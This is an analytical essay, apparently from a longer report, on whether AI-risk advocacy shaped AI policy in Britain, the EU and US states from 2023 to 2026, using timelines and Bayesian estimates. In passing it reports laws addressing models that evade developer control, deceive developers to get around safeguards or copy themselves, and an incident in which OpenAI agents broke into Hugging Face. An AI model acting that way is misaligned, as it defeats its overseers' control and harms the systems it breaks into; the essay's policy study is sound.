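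A story can pass all these tests even if the cause it describes was unnecessary. Each of the two marksmen contributed to the death, and a contribution analysis of either would confirm his role. Contribution analysis therefore tests something closer to what the Shapley value measures than to counterfactual impact, but it doesn't produce a number. Another weakness is that the organisation under review often writes the theory of change. It has a strong incentive to leave out steps that failed, and it may write the theory afterwards to fit what happened.

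Political scientists who study lobbying have experience with exaggerated claims of influence. Andreas Dür reviewed their methods in *Measuring Interest Group Influence in the EU* (2008) and found three in common use: process tracing, asking lobbyists or people who watched them work which groups had influence, and comparing what each group wanted with what it got.

Asking people which groups had influence measures reputation. Groups may exaggerate their influence to please members and donors or play it down to avoid alarming opponents, and observers tend to notice whoever is loudest. Comparing what a group wanted with what happened avoids relying on anyone's word, but it doesn't separate influence from luck. By this measure, the signatories of the pause letter failed on their main request, since no laboratory paused, but did better on audits and new regulators. However, people who worried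 mainly about present harms and some companies had also asked for audits, so the signatories would score well on audits even if their letter had made no difference.

Dür recommended using several methods together because their errors differ, but this works only if the errors are in fact different. If an evaluator interviews the campaigners, reads their account of events and scores the results against the goals they now say they had, all three methods rely on the same people.

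### Why advocacy resists evaluation

In *The Elusive Craft of Evaluating Advocacy* (2011), the political scientist Steven Teles and the policy writer Mark Schmitt argued that much of this effort was misplaced, because politics is too chaotic and slow for the measures that funders use elsewhere. A charity that vaccinates children can count the children and repeat what worked. An advocacy campaign may seem to be failing for years and then succeed in a month, for reasons that have little to do with the campaigners. A tactic that worked once may fail the next time because opponents have learned from it.

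In *how to evaluate advocacy*, the philosopher Peter Levine illustrated the difficulty with two American campaigns on which donors had spent heavily, one for health care reform and one on climate change. The health campaign got its law after a 20-year struggle, while the climate campaign failed. This doesn't show that the health campaigners were better at their job, or that the money spent on climate was wasted. An evaluator in 2009 would have judged the health campaign more harshly than one in 2011, although most of the work was the same.

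Teles and Schmitt concluded that a funder should spread its money over many bets, wait as long as it can and judge the advocates instead of their individual campaigns. They suggested asking whether an organisation adapts when circumstances change, has good connections and is valuable to other people in politics. A later article in the Stanford Social Innovation Review quotes them as saying that this takes "trained judgment", a craft that depends on tacit knowledge, much like an intelligence analyst's. The article argues that evaluators of advocacy could be more rigorous than this. In 2023 the consultancy Firetail interviewed Teles and Schmitt for *A shield not a sword* and credited them with its emphasis on evaluating in order to learn.

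Their advice is more useful to a funder choosing whom to support next than to a historian who wants to know what a past campaign achieved, because an able, adaptable and well-connected organisation can still spend ten years pushing for something that would have happened anyway. Trained judgement also relies on testimony that may be biased in ways that are harder to spot than exaggeration in an annual report. Most people who know AI policy well enough to judge its advocates have worked with them, taken money from the same funders or argued against them in public.

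## Documents and timing: the United Kingdom and the European Union

Dated government documents help check what campaigners and officials remember, because a warning can't have caused a decision ministers had already made. Britain and the European Union both had plans for AI before the pause letter and revised them during 2023, so their documents show what changed and when.

### Britain's change of course

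| Date in 2023 | The British government | The advocates |
|---|---|---|
| 13 March | Announced a taskforce to build British AI capability | |
| 22 March | | Published the pause letter |
| 29 March | Published a white paper on AI regulation | |
| 24 April | Gave the taskforce £100 million | |
| 24 May | Discussed "existential threats" with three company heads | |
| 30 May | | Published the extinction statement |
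| 7 June | Announced a summit on AI safety | |
| 18 June | Appointed Ian Hogarth to lead the taskforce | |
| 26 October | Announced the AI Safety Institute | |
| 1–2 November | Held the summit at Bletchley Park | |

British interest in language models began with economic ambition. In December 2022, soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT, a committee of outside experts that advised ministers wrote to the science minister. *AI Council*, a web page on the committee's work, describes the letter as calling for a plan to "secure advantage in Large Language Models". The following March the UK government announced a taskforce on foundation models, which are large models that developers can adapt to many uses. The government wanted Britain to have "sovereign capability" in the technology and cited ChatGPT and Google's chatbot Bard as evidence of its potential, but the paragraph announcing the taskforce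 does not mention danger.

The UK government's white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, came out a week after the pause letter. The law firm Shoosmiths points out in *The UK approach to generative AI* that the white paper discusses generative AI directly, unlike the government's July 2022 policy paper. The white paper gives existential risk half a sentence in a box, listing it among the "high impact but low probability" risks that a proposed central office would monitor.

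A week is too short to write a white paper and get it through Whitehall, so officials had almost certainly written that half-sentence before the letter appeared. They may have found the idea in the work cited in the footnotes, which includes material from Anthropic and the safety company Conjecture on how to align AI with human intentions. The footnotes also cite a 2021 paper by the policy researcher Jess Whittlestone and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark on why governments should monitor AI. Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk hosts that paper on its website. People who worried about catastrophe therefore already had some readers in government, though not much influence on the policy.

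The April funding was still mostly aimed at economic growth. In *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*, the UK government promised to spend the money on AI infrastructure and on buying AI for public services, and predicted large productivity gains. It also wanted Britain to set the world's standard for AI safety, partly because businesses and the public would more readily adopt AI they trusted.

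A month later Rishi Sunak, the prime minister, met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Their joint statement, in the UK government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), lists risks "ranging from disinformation and national security, to existential threats". The extinction statement came out six days later, so its publication can't explain why Downing Street took up the idea of existential risk. But the two may still be connected, because all three executives signed the extinction statement and may already have known about it when they met Sunak.

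The extinction statement could still have prompted the summit. The UK government's *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence*, published eight days after the statement, referred to experts who had warned "last week" that AI might endanger humanity. It also mentioned the meeting with the company heads and a recent G7 summit in Japan. Eight days is enough time to announce an international summit, though very little time to organise one, and the government had not yet named a venue or a date more precise than the autumn.

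The taskforce's purpose changed most clearly in June, when Sunak chose Hogarth to lead it. Hogarth was a technology investor who had warned in the Financial Times in April about a race to build "God-like AI". The UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce* described safety research as a key focus for the months before the summit and reported that AI companies had promised the taskforce early or priority access to their models. In September, the UK government's *Frontier AI Taskforce* (2023) described the taskforce's first months of work. By then, the taskforce had a new name and an advisory board that included national security experts.

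In his speech of 26 October, Sunak quoted the extinction statement in full. He argued that leaders had to take the danger seriously when so many of the biggest developers were warning about it, though he told listeners not to lose sleep over it and admitted that some experts thought it would never arise. He also said the taskforce's £100 million was more than any other country had provided for AI safety. In April the government had promised the same money for infrastructure and public services.

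Markson (2023), in *Government AI taskforce to become an institute*, reported that the new AI Safety Institute would take over the taskforce's research and testing, while the science department would remain responsible for finding public uses for AI and strengthening Britain's own capabilities.

### Other reasons for the change

ChatGPT's release easily explains why Britain set up a taskforce. It explains the later interest in catastrophe less well, because ministers had known about ChatGPT for months when they announced a taskforce devoted to capability. But they may have needed time to absorb the news, and OpenAI released the much stronger GPT-4 the day after the announcement. The institute's founding document, the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), supports the ChatGPT explanation. Its foreword calls ChatGPT's release "a Sputnik moment for humanity" and doesn't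 mention any open letter.

Tudorache, a Romanian politician who was helping to steer the EU's AI law through the European Parliament, credited the pause letter instead. He told reporters that Sunak began to warn about AI in earnest only after it appeared, and that until then everyone in Britain had been "asleep at the wheel", according to ITPro Today's *World Leaders Are Gathering at the U.K.'s AI Summit* (2023). He had an obvious interest in making the British look late, since he was defending a law the EU had been working on for years. His remark also covers only the order of events, and GPT-4 came out in the same month as the letter.

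The companies had good access to Sunak, and many researchers and campaigners suspected him of courting the companies while the economy was weak. He later became an adviser to Anthropic. The UK government's *Advice Letter Rishi Sunak Senior Advisor Anthropic PBC* records one meeting with the company while he was in office, the May discussion, though he may also have encountered it at large events. The letter found no suggestion that he had made any decisions in expectation of the job. The May meeting nevertheless produced the statement about existential threats.

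Company access is hard to separate from the warnings as an explanation, because the company heads were themselves giving warnings. If Amodei told Sunak that AI might become uncontrollable and Sunak believed him, then advocacy influenced Sunak. The explanation that does compete with advocacy is that Sunak wanted the companies' investment and chose a subject they liked. This would explain why he refused to "rush to regulate", but it explains less well why he built an institute to test their models.

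Several of Sunak's advisers took catastrophic risk seriously. Nitarshan Rajkumar, a doctoral student of the Cambridge AI safety researcher David Krueger, joined the science department as an adviser in April. When Rajkumar left in 2024, Hogarth said that he had done "an extraordinary amount to make the AI Safety Institute happen", according to UKTN's *AI Safety Institute co-creator leaves civil service* (2024). Farewell praise is often generous, but Hogarth chose to praise him for this specific achievement. The UK government's official biography *Henry De Zoete* credits De Zoete, another adviser, with leading the work on both the institute and the summit. Matt Clifford, Sunak's representative for the summit, told an effective altruism conference in June that people who cared about AI safety should consider joining the government. A government spokesperson denied that Clifford was part of the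 core effective altruism movement and disputed the movement's influence on policy.

These advisers are a rival explanation to the pause letter, since they might have persuaded Sunak without it. They are also one of the ways a decade of advocacy reached him. Haydn Belfield, who worked at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and considered himself an effective altruist, said in 2023 that groups like his had lobbied the government for years and that he wasn't sure they had become any better at it. He thought the world had simply "gotten worse". His doubts deserve some weight because he had reason to claim credit.

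Joe White, Britain's technology envoy to the United States, gave a different explanation for the summit's subject. He said Sunak had chosen existential risk to avoid duplicating work in other forums, such as the G7, which was writing a code of conduct for AI companies. This is plausible, but White's remarks appeared in the American press the day after the White House issued an order concerned largely with present harms, and it was more diplomatic to call the difference a division of labour than a disagreement. Avoiding duplication also explains only why Britain passed over subjects that others had taken, not how existential risk became a respectable alternative.

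Gill, in *Rishi Sunak's AI summit gamble paid off*, suggested that Sunak was also thinking about his legacy, and that Britain wanted to offer a flexible alternative to the EU's rules after leaving the bloc. Both are good reasons to hold a summit on AI, but they would apply equally to a summit on AI in medicine.

### Putting numbers on the evidence

Bayes' rule can show how far the British evidence should change someone's mind about why the government concentrated on catastrophic risk. ChatGPT already explains why the government took an interest in AI. One explanation for the focus on catastrophic risk is that the warnings were needed, and that without a decade of advocacy Britain would have had a taskforce and perhaps a summit in 2023, but with a different focus. The other is that ChatGPT and the government's search for a distinctive role would have led it to the same subject in the same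 year, even without the warnings.

The percentages below are illustrative guesses. They estimate how likely each piece of evidence would be under each explanation.

| Evidence | If the warnings were needed | If they were not | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The March plan was about capability, not danger | 80% | 50% | 1.6 |
| Downing Street listed existential threats after meeting company heads in May | 50% | 25% | 2 |
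| Sunak gave the taskforce to someone who had publicly warned of catastrophe | 60% | 20% | 3 |
| The institute's foreword starts with ChatGPT and mentions no open letter | 50% | 80% | 0.625 |
| The envoy said the aim was to avoid duplicating other forums | 30% | 60% | 0.5 |

The March plan is slight evidence that the warnings had an effect because, if ChatGPT had been enough to make ministers fear a catastrophe, some of that fear would probably have appeared by then. The table omits Sunak's quotation of the extinction statement. He would have been just as likely to quote it if he had already settled on the subject, so its ratio is close to 1.

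Multiplying the five ratios gives 1.6 × 2 × 3 × 0.625 × 0.5 = 3. Someone who began by thinking there was a 50 per cent chance that the warnings were needed should now think there is a 75 per cent chance. A sceptic who began at 25 per cent should now be at 50 per cent.

Multiplying the ratios is valid only if the pieces of evidence are independent, and they may not be. The same adviser could have arranged the May meeting and recommended Hogarth. If those two pieces of evidence together should have a ratio of only 3, the combined ratio for all the evidence falls to 1.5, and the two readers' probabilities become 60 and 33 per cent.

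Hogarth's appointment matters most. If it was equally likely under both explanations, its ratio is 1 and the other four cancel out exactly, so readers should keep their original estimates. This could reasonably be true, since Hogarth had co-written a well-known annual report on AI since 2018, and the government had modelled the taskforce on its Covid vaccine taskforce, which a venture capitalist had also led. But Britain had other technology investors who had not just published an article about the possible destruction of humanity. Minutes or emails in which officials discussed the candidates would be more useful evidence than another dozen speeches.

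### What the warnings changed in Britain

The 2023 letters had no existence effect on the taskforce, which came before them. They more plausibly had one on the summit and the institute. Sunak might well have held some kind of AI summit anyway, but limiting it to the dangers of frontier AI would have been an odd choice if nobody prominent had been talking about those dangers.

The clearest effect is on content. Between March and November, a body that the government had created to build and buy AI became one that tests it. Loss of control was one of the institute's four initial areas of testing, along with misuse, harm to society, and the security of the models' safeguards. The warnings had much less effect on regulation. The government stated in the founding document that the institute "is not a regulator", and it began with no power to make companies hand over their models. Tudorache complained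 that it made no sense to see a substantial risk and then do nothing about it. His complaint was a little unfair, since Gill counts an agreement on testing models and an international scientific report led by Bengio among the summit's results, but neither was binding.

The letters probably did not lead to the creation of the UK's central office for monitoring AI risks. A ministerial statement to Parliament in September announced that the office was operating and mentioned "growing concern" about frontier AI, but the government had already promised the office in March.

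In February 2025 the Labour government, which had replaced Sunak's, renamed the institute the AI Security Institute (AISI) to emphasise crime and national security. AISI has continued its main work of testing leading models before companies release them, advising governments and funding outside research, with more than £15 million in grants. Its staff also kept their influence. The UK government's *Appointment of Jade Leung as the Prime Minister's AI Adviser* (2025) records that Leung remained the institute's chief technology officer when Labour's prime minister made her his adviser. De Zoete, who led the institute's creation under Sunak, is now its director.

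If the warnings led to the institute's creation, its survival under a different party suggests that their effect was lasting. The new name, however, suggests that the institute no longer depends on fears of extinction. A government worried about hackers and chemical weapons would also want to test frontier models, and might have set up an institute a few years later without the warnings. So the warnings may only have made the institute start earlier. Even so, a few years' head start is useful to a body that has to recruit scarce experts and win the trust of AI companies.

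### General-purpose AI in the European drafts

The European Union was already writing a law on AI when ChatGPT appeared. The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act sorted AI by what people used it for, so software that screened job applicants would face strict rules and a spam filter would not. This worked badly for general-purpose AI, such as a language model that can do both jobs. The Commission, the elected Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, had to agree on the final text.

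| Date | Text | What it did about general-purpose AI | Already public |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | Commission proposal | Set no specific rules | Neither |
| November 2021 | Council draft | Mentioned it, mainly to exempt it | Neither |
| May 2022 | Council draft | Gave its makers some duties | Neither |
| December 2022 | Council position | Applied some high-risk rules, with details to follow | ChatGPT, for six days |
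| By March 2023 | Parliament negotiators' proposal | Treated chatbots that write complex text as high-risk | ChatGPT |
| June 2023 | Parliament position | Set separate duties for foundation models | ChatGPT and the pause letter |
| October 2023 | Draft compromise | Added a top tier for "very capable" models | ChatGPT and the pause letter |
| March 2024 | Final Act | Set duties for all such models and more for the strongest | ChatGPT and the pause letter |

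National governments had negotiated the December 2022 text for months, so ChatGPT can hardly have inspired it. Members of the Parliament had been arguing about general-purpose AI since the summer of 2022, according to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte*, a 2023 investigation by a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying. ChatGPT made the argument much more heated. By March 2023, Tudorache and his fellow negotiator Brando Benifei wanted to treat systems like ChatGPT as high-risk by default. Axel Voss, a conservative member, objected that this would catch many activities that weren't risky at all.

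The Parliament then replaced that idea with a narrower one. Its June text required the makers of foundation models to deal with foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment and democracy. Companies whose models generated text or pictures would also have to summarise the copyrighted material in their training data. Little of this resembles the pause letter's warning about "nonhuman minds". But in April, Tudorache, Benifei and ten other members working on the text had published a reply to the letter that shared some of its concerns, called other parts alarmist and promised rules designed for foundation models. The reply is good evidence that the letter got their attention, but weaker evidence that it changed their plans, since they were already working on rules for ChatGPT when the letter came out.

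### What the campaigners asked for

The Future of Life Institute had lobbied on the Act since 2021, long before it organised the pause letter. In *AI Act Trilogue*, Brakel and Uuk (2023) set out the institute's requests for the last round of negotiations. They wanted the law to address not just ChatGPT but also systems that could make plans or help create dangerous chemicals, though they also wrote about discrimination and disinformation. Their five main requests were moderately successful.

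| Request | Final Act |
|---|---|
| One definition covering foundation models and generative AI | Mostly granted: one category, with extra duties for the strongest models |
| Checks by AI companies on who their customers are and what they do with the model | Not granted |
| Compulsory assessment by outside bodies | Not granted: companies are responsible for their own testing |
| No escape for a company that declares its model unsuitable for high-risk uses | Granted |
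| A new EU agency for AI | Partly granted: an AI Office inside the Commission |

The AI Now Institute, a research group concerned mainly with present harms, made the same requests for different reasons. It published a brief in April 2023 with Timnit Gebru and other critics of the AI industry, and more than 50 people and organisations signed it. They wanted a broad definition of general-purpose AI, and argued that developers should not be able to avoid responsibility with a legal disclaimer. They thought that general-purpose models had already caused wide-ranging harm, and that regulators needed to examine the developers' choice of data and design because the businesses that used the models couldn't fix the problems later.

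Most of the requests that the two groups shared succeeded, so either group might have been unnecessary to that result. The Parliament had also proposed an AI Office itself. The two requests that failed outright, customer checks and compulsory outside assessment, were not among the main points of the AI Now brief. Customer checks failed even though Brakel and Uuk could cite support for them from Microsoft and OpenAI. If the Future of Life Institute had great influence of its own, that influence should have shown in these two requests.

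The rules for the strongest models are better evidence that AI risk advocacy in general had an effect. The final Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Its maker must then test it, reduce the risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. The preamble's examples of systemic risk include biological weapons, loss of control and models that copy themselves, alongside bias and disinformation. ChatGPT was not causing any of the first three in 2023, and groups concerned with present harms were not asking for rules about them. The people who had been writing about these risks for years are therefore the most likely to have brought them to the negotiators.

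But the tiers also appealed to some companies. In October 2023 Microsoft argued that the Act should cover only the most capable models. Its paper is dated four days before the press reported that negotiators were considering a top tier, and Corporate Europe Observatory concluded that Microsoft had inside information. Google wanted the negotiators to reject the top tier. The Act's final structure could therefore be a compromise between people who feared the strongest models and companies that wanted fewer rules for the rest.

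### The companies and the last-minute exemption

Companies and trade associations met European politicians and officials about AI far more often than civil society groups did. Corporate Europe Observatory counted 277 meetings about AI that members of the European Parliament registered in 2023. Of these, 185 were with companies and trade associations, and about one in ten were with civil society groups. Senior Commission officials held 97 such meetings, 84 with industry and 12 with civil society. The Observatory wants less corporate influence and chose examples that support that view, but it took the Parliament's figures from members' own declarations.

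The companies mostly asked the EU to regulate uses of AI rather than the models themselves, which would have shifted responsibility to their customers. Altman said that OpenAI might leave Europe if it couldn't comply, though he later withdrew the threat. Meta sent governments 134 pages of suggested wording. The Observatory credits this lobbying for the Parliament's retreat from treating all general-purpose AI as high-risk. It may be right, but its evidence is largely that the retreat followed the meetings, and many campaigners' claims have the same weakness.

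In November the French, German and Italian governments opposed any binding rules for foundation models. France had hopes for Mistral, a start-up that had raised €105 million four weeks after its founding, and Germany had its own promising company, Aleph Alpha. The Parliament's negotiators walked out of a meeting, and for a few weeks it seemed the whole Act might fail. In early December the negotiators reached a deal that kept the rules.

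ControlAI, a group that campaigns against the development of superintelligence, lists "Defeated exemption for foundation models" among the achievements of its *Campaign against exemptions for Foundation Models in the EU AI Act*, along with drawing press and public attention to the issue. It offers no evidence that it contributed to the defeat. The Parliament already had reasons to resist the exemption. It had voted for rules on foundation models in June, its negotiators had staked their reputations on them, and many groups concerned with rights and copyright also wanted them. Elections were due in June 2024, so governments that held out risked losing the Act. ControlAI may have helped by making the exemption embarrassing, but it would probably have claimed the victory whether or not it had. A negotiator's account of who changed the three governments' minds would be much more useful.

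### What the warnings changed in Europe

The EU AI Act would exist without the 2023 warnings, and it would almost certainly contain some rules for general-purpose AI, since the Council had drafted them in 2022. The Future of Life Institute's earlier lobbying might have helped get those first rules into the text. But general-purpose AI was an obvious gap in a law that regulated AI by its use, and someone else would probably have noticed it.

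The warnings don't seem to have sped up the Act either, since the elections set the deadline and the Act was already in its final stages. If anything, the effort to regulate the strongest models nearly delayed it, as the talks almost collapsed over that issue. Advocates were responsible for little of that risk, because ChatGPT had made a fight over foundation models likely anyway.

The warnings probably affected the Act's content, chiefly through the extra duties for the strongest models. An earlier episode supports this, but also shows the limits of warnings alone. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger served on the Commission's expert group on AI before the Commission proposed the Act, and asked for firm limits on artificial general intelligence and on systems that people could no longer understand or control. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, nobody took him seriously. Less than five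 years later, the EU's negotiators were discussing special rules for models that "may not yet be fully understood". By then, ChatGPT had given politicians a reason to listen to Metzinger's argument, which had changed little.

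## Documents and timing: the United States

When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, the United States had no AI law in progress like the European one, so there is no series of drafts to compare. The closest thing to a baseline is the *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, which the White House published the month before. This voluntary guide deals mainly with discrimination by algorithms, intrusive data collection and automated decisions that people cannot challenge. It does not discuss AI escaping human control. Nine months after publishing it, the White House was asking companies to check whether their models could copy themselves.

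### The commitments and the executive order

Seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, made voluntary commitments on 21 July 2023. They promised to test models before release, let outsiders test them, protect model weights from theft and develop ways to label AI-made content. The tests were to cover biological weapons, hacking, self-replication and bias.

People who feared a catastrophe had been writing about self-replicating AI for years, while groups that campaigned on present harms had shown little interest in it. The White House therefore very likely got the idea from AI risk advocates, or from companies that shared their worries. But the promise may not have changed what the companies did, since OpenAI had already let an outside group test GPT-4 for self-replication before releasing it in March.

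President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 made some reporting compulsory. Companies training a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations had to tell the government about the training, how they protected the model's weights and the results of their safety tests. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report those too. Most of the order dealt with other subjects, such as discrimination, privacy, jobs and visas for skilled workers.

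The threshold was so high that probably no model had yet reached it. ChatGPT may explain why Biden wanted an order on AI, but it is a weaker explanation for a rule aimed at future models. People worried about such models are a more likely source, and the pause letter had asked for oversight of large pools of computing power. However, Biden's officials had their own reason to watch computing power. In October 2022, before ChatGPT or the letter, they had restricted exports of advanced chips to China on national security grounds.

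### Fellows in Congress and the agencies

Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (2023) reported that Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker worried about catastrophic risks, was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. Open Philanthropy is close to the effective altruism movement and gets most of its money from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It paid the fellows through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit it had in effect created in 2022.

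Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, relied on three senators to lead on AI legislation, and each of the three had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who wanted the government to license AI developers, had a fellow who came straight from OpenAI. Other fellows worked in the defence, homeland security and state departments.

The release of ChatGPT can't have prompted the fellowship programme, because Open Philanthropy had a document describing it by August 2022, three months earlier. According to the document, the programme would consider people who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks, though it also welcomed other views. Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, told Politico that it did not screen applicants for belief in long-term risks or steer fellows to particular offices.

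A fellow's presence in a senator's office proves access but not influence. Senators who already cared about AI were the most likely to want a specialist, so the fellows may have ended up in offices that would have worked on AI legislation anyway. Without Horizon, some of those offices could have taken a fellow from TechCongress or the American Association for the Advancement of Science, which run similar programmes. Some Horizon fellows had little to do with frontier AI. The fellow at the Senate Commerce Committee worked mostly on a law about computer chips, according to an aide, and a spokesperson for Senator Todd Young said his office's fellow had "limited involvement in AI policymaking".

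A better test would compare offices that asked for a fellow and got one with offices that asked but did not get one. Drafts of the same bill from before and after a fellow arrived would also help. Politico had neither, and the senators' offices had a reason to insist that the senators made their own decisions.

Licensing is the easiest of the network's ideas to trace. In April 2023 Jeff Alstott of the think tank RAND, which received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy that year, circulated a proposal to license advanced AI. He said he had shared it with about 40 congressional staff from both parties. Blumenthal and the Republican senator Josh Hawley later put licensing into their plan for an AI law, but Altman had asked the Senate for licensing in May, so the senators could have taken the idea from him. Congress did not pass a licensing requirement.

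Alstott also testified to a Senate panel that September. Mitt Romney, a Republican senator, said that Alstott and other witnesses had "underscored the fright that exists in my soul". This is good evidence that the testimony affected Romney, although "underscored" suggests that he was already frightened.

The executive branch may have been easier to influence than Congress. Alstott and RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, had both worked in Biden's White House, and Politico reported in December 2023 that RAND had helped to draft the executive order. Advising on a text is closer to changing its content than having a colleague on staff is. But the White House chose its advisers, and may have chosen people who would recommend what it already wanted.

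### The order's short life

President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. It had lasted less than 15 months. If AI risk advocacy was responsible for the reporting rule, it was also responsible for whatever the government learned from the rule before the revocation, but for little after it.

Salib (2025), in *For AI Safety Regulation, a Bird in the Hand Is Worth Many*, calls the order "quite light-touch" and says it contained no substantive safety mandates. That description leaves out the compulsory reporting rule, but he is right that the order did not force anyone to make a model safer. A month after the revocation, Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future. Trump took more than 16 months to issue a fuller order of his own (The Korea Times, *Trump dismisses need for guardrails as a 'SICK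 conspiracy' against AI*, 2026).

Unlike Britain's institute, Biden's reporting rule did not survive a change of party, partly because a president can cancel a predecessor's order with a signature. The difference also suggests that testing frontier models was still controversial in Washington after a decade of warnings, since Trump would otherwise have had less to gain from cancelling the rule. The federal AI safety institute that Biden's government set up at the same time as the rule still kept testing models under a new name, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. By then, California legislators had also copied the rule's 10²⁶ threshold into a bill.

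### California's first attempt

California State Senator Scott Wiener introduced the bill, SB 1047, in February 2024. Advocates were directly involved, since its official sponsors included the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, which published the extinction statement. The bill applied to models that took more than 10²⁶ calculations and cost over $100 million to train. Their developers would have to write and publish a safety plan, take reasonable care to prevent a disaster, and be able to shut the model down. The state's attorney general could sue developers who did not comply.

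Wiener weakened the bill several times to meet objections. For example, Salib recounts that when critics complained that the bill was too vague about when a model had contributed to a disaster, the sponsors excluded cases where the model had only provided information available elsewhere. The legislature passed the bill in August, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. He argued that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller ones might be just as dangerous.

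In the month before the veto, Newsom signed 17 other bills on generative AI, covering subjects such as deepfakes, labels for AI-made content and the disclosure of training data. These bills are a useful comparison because they came from the same legislature in the same year, and everyone involved had seen ChatGPT. They suggest that without the advocates, California would still have regulated AI a good deal but said very little about catastrophe. The comparison is imperfect, since other legislators may have left that subject alone because Wiener was already working on it.

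### From the veto to SB 53

Newsom asked a group of experts to suggest a better approach. One of the group's leaders was Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had publicly opposed SB 1047. In its final report, in June 2025, the group recommended that developers disclose more about their safety practices and report dangerous incidents, and that the law protect whistleblowers. It also favoured assessment by outsiders. SB 1047 had contained a version of each of these measures.

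The report supports the advocates' ideas more strongly than a campaign group's endorsement would, because Li did not want to rescue the bill. It is weaker evidence that the ideas would not have been proposed without the advocates. Aviation and medicine have had incident reports for decades, and a group of experts asked how to regulate any dangerous technology might have suggested them.

Wiener turned much of the report into SB 53, which Newsom signed exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047. Like SB 1047, SB 53 applies only to very large models, and its strictest duties apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million. Newsom's published objection to SB 1047 therefore can't have been decisive, and the bigger difference between the two bills was in what they required developers to do.

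| Idea in SB 1047 | What later state laws did with it |
|---|---|
| Publish a safety plan | California, New York and Illinois kept it |
| Report dangerous incidents within 72 hours | California allows 15 days in most cases; New York kept 72 hours |
| Protect whistleblowers | California kept it |
| Hire an outside auditor every year | California and New York dropped it; Illinois brought it back |
| Take reasonable care to prevent a disaster | California dropped it; New York's legislature passed a version, but the final law omits it |
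| Be able to shut a model down | California and New York dropped it |
| Check who is renting large amounts of computing power | California and New York dropped it |

The surviving ideas mostly require companies to disclose what they are doing. California dropped the ones that would have made companies change what they do or made it easier to sue them. Similarly, the Future of Life Institute asked for customer checks and compulsory outside assessment in Europe and got neither.

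SB 53's definitions are the clearest sign of the advocates' influence. The risks it covers include a model that evades its developer's control, and the incidents companies must report include a model that deceives its developer to get around safeguards. Developers must also assess the risks of models they use only internally. ChatGPT did not evade control or deceive its developer in 2022, and the bills on deepfakes did not mention these risks, but the advocates had worried about them for years. California would very probably have passed AI laws without AI risk advocacy, but it is hard to see how SB 53 would have been among them.

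The law's effect on companies is less certain. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all published safety frameworks before SB 53 passed, so for them the law largely made a voluntary practice mandatory. It matters more if a company later wants to abandon its framework, or for a new company that would not have written one. Legislators could also have based the law's content on these frameworks rather than on the campaigners' proposals. The two influences are difficult to separate because many of the people who wrote the frameworks shared the campaigners' fears.

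### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, while Congress was considering a ten-year ban on state AI laws. Salib compared the New York bill with SB 1047 and found them very similar. Both applied to developers who spent at least $100 million on training, left them to choose their own safety measures and did not let private citizens sue. The RAISE Act also required "appropriate" safeguards against disasters that killed more than 100 people or did over $1 billion in damage. The state could seek between $10 million and $30 million from a developer that broke the rules.

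Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after negotiating changes that brought it much closer to SB 53. The maximum fine for a first violation is now $1 million, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Advocates had thus got a general duty to prevent disasters through the legislatures of two large Democratic states, but neither governor accepted that duty.

Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is broadly similar but also requires large developers to hire independent auditors every year from 2028. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), describes it as the first state law to do so. The Illinois legislature normally finishes its session at the end of May, so the Hugging Face break-in almost certainly came too late to influence the audit requirement. California had dropped the idea in 2025, and Anthropic's announcement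 about Mythos in April 2026 may have helped revive it.

These laws shouldn't count as three independent successes, because each state's legislators could read the earlier texts. Salib had predicted this copying, arguing that other states would find it easier to reuse New York's clauses than to write incompatible ones. Without SB 1047, the later laws would probably have been different, so that failed bill may have had more effect than any of the open letters.

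Salib was puzzled that several writers accepted that AI might kill large numbers of people and still opposed every law aimed at preventing it. Kevin Frazier, for example, objected that the RAISE Act's terms were ambiguous and that there might not be enough auditors. Salib replied that objections like these would apply to almost any law. The dispute shows that convincing people of the danger did not always win their support for a bill. Advocates also needed legislators willing to compromise on the details.

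The state laws have lasted better than Biden's order so far. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the proposed ban on state AI laws from Trump's budget bill. Many senators were defending states' rights or laws on child safety, so the vote is weak evidence of their views on frontier AI.

### The order of events in 2026

In 2026, alarming new models, accidents and warnings came so close together that it is hard to tell which of them, if any, prompted what politicians did next, but their dates rule some of them out.

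| Date | New models and incidents | Warnings | Politicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and restricted access to it | | |
| 21 May | | | The White House cancelled the signing of an order on AI |
| 2 June | | | Trump signed a weaker version |
| July | OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face | | |
| 28 July | | AI company staff asked for help in slowing AI down | |
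| 3 September | OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra | | Senator Bernie Sanders announced a bill to ban superintelligence |
| 8 September | | Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic | |
| 12 September | | Amodei called for a slowdown | |
| 14 September | | | Trump called the danger a "hoax" |
| 23 September | | | Sanders presented the full bill |
| 29 September | | | AI executives signed a voluntary accord at the White House |
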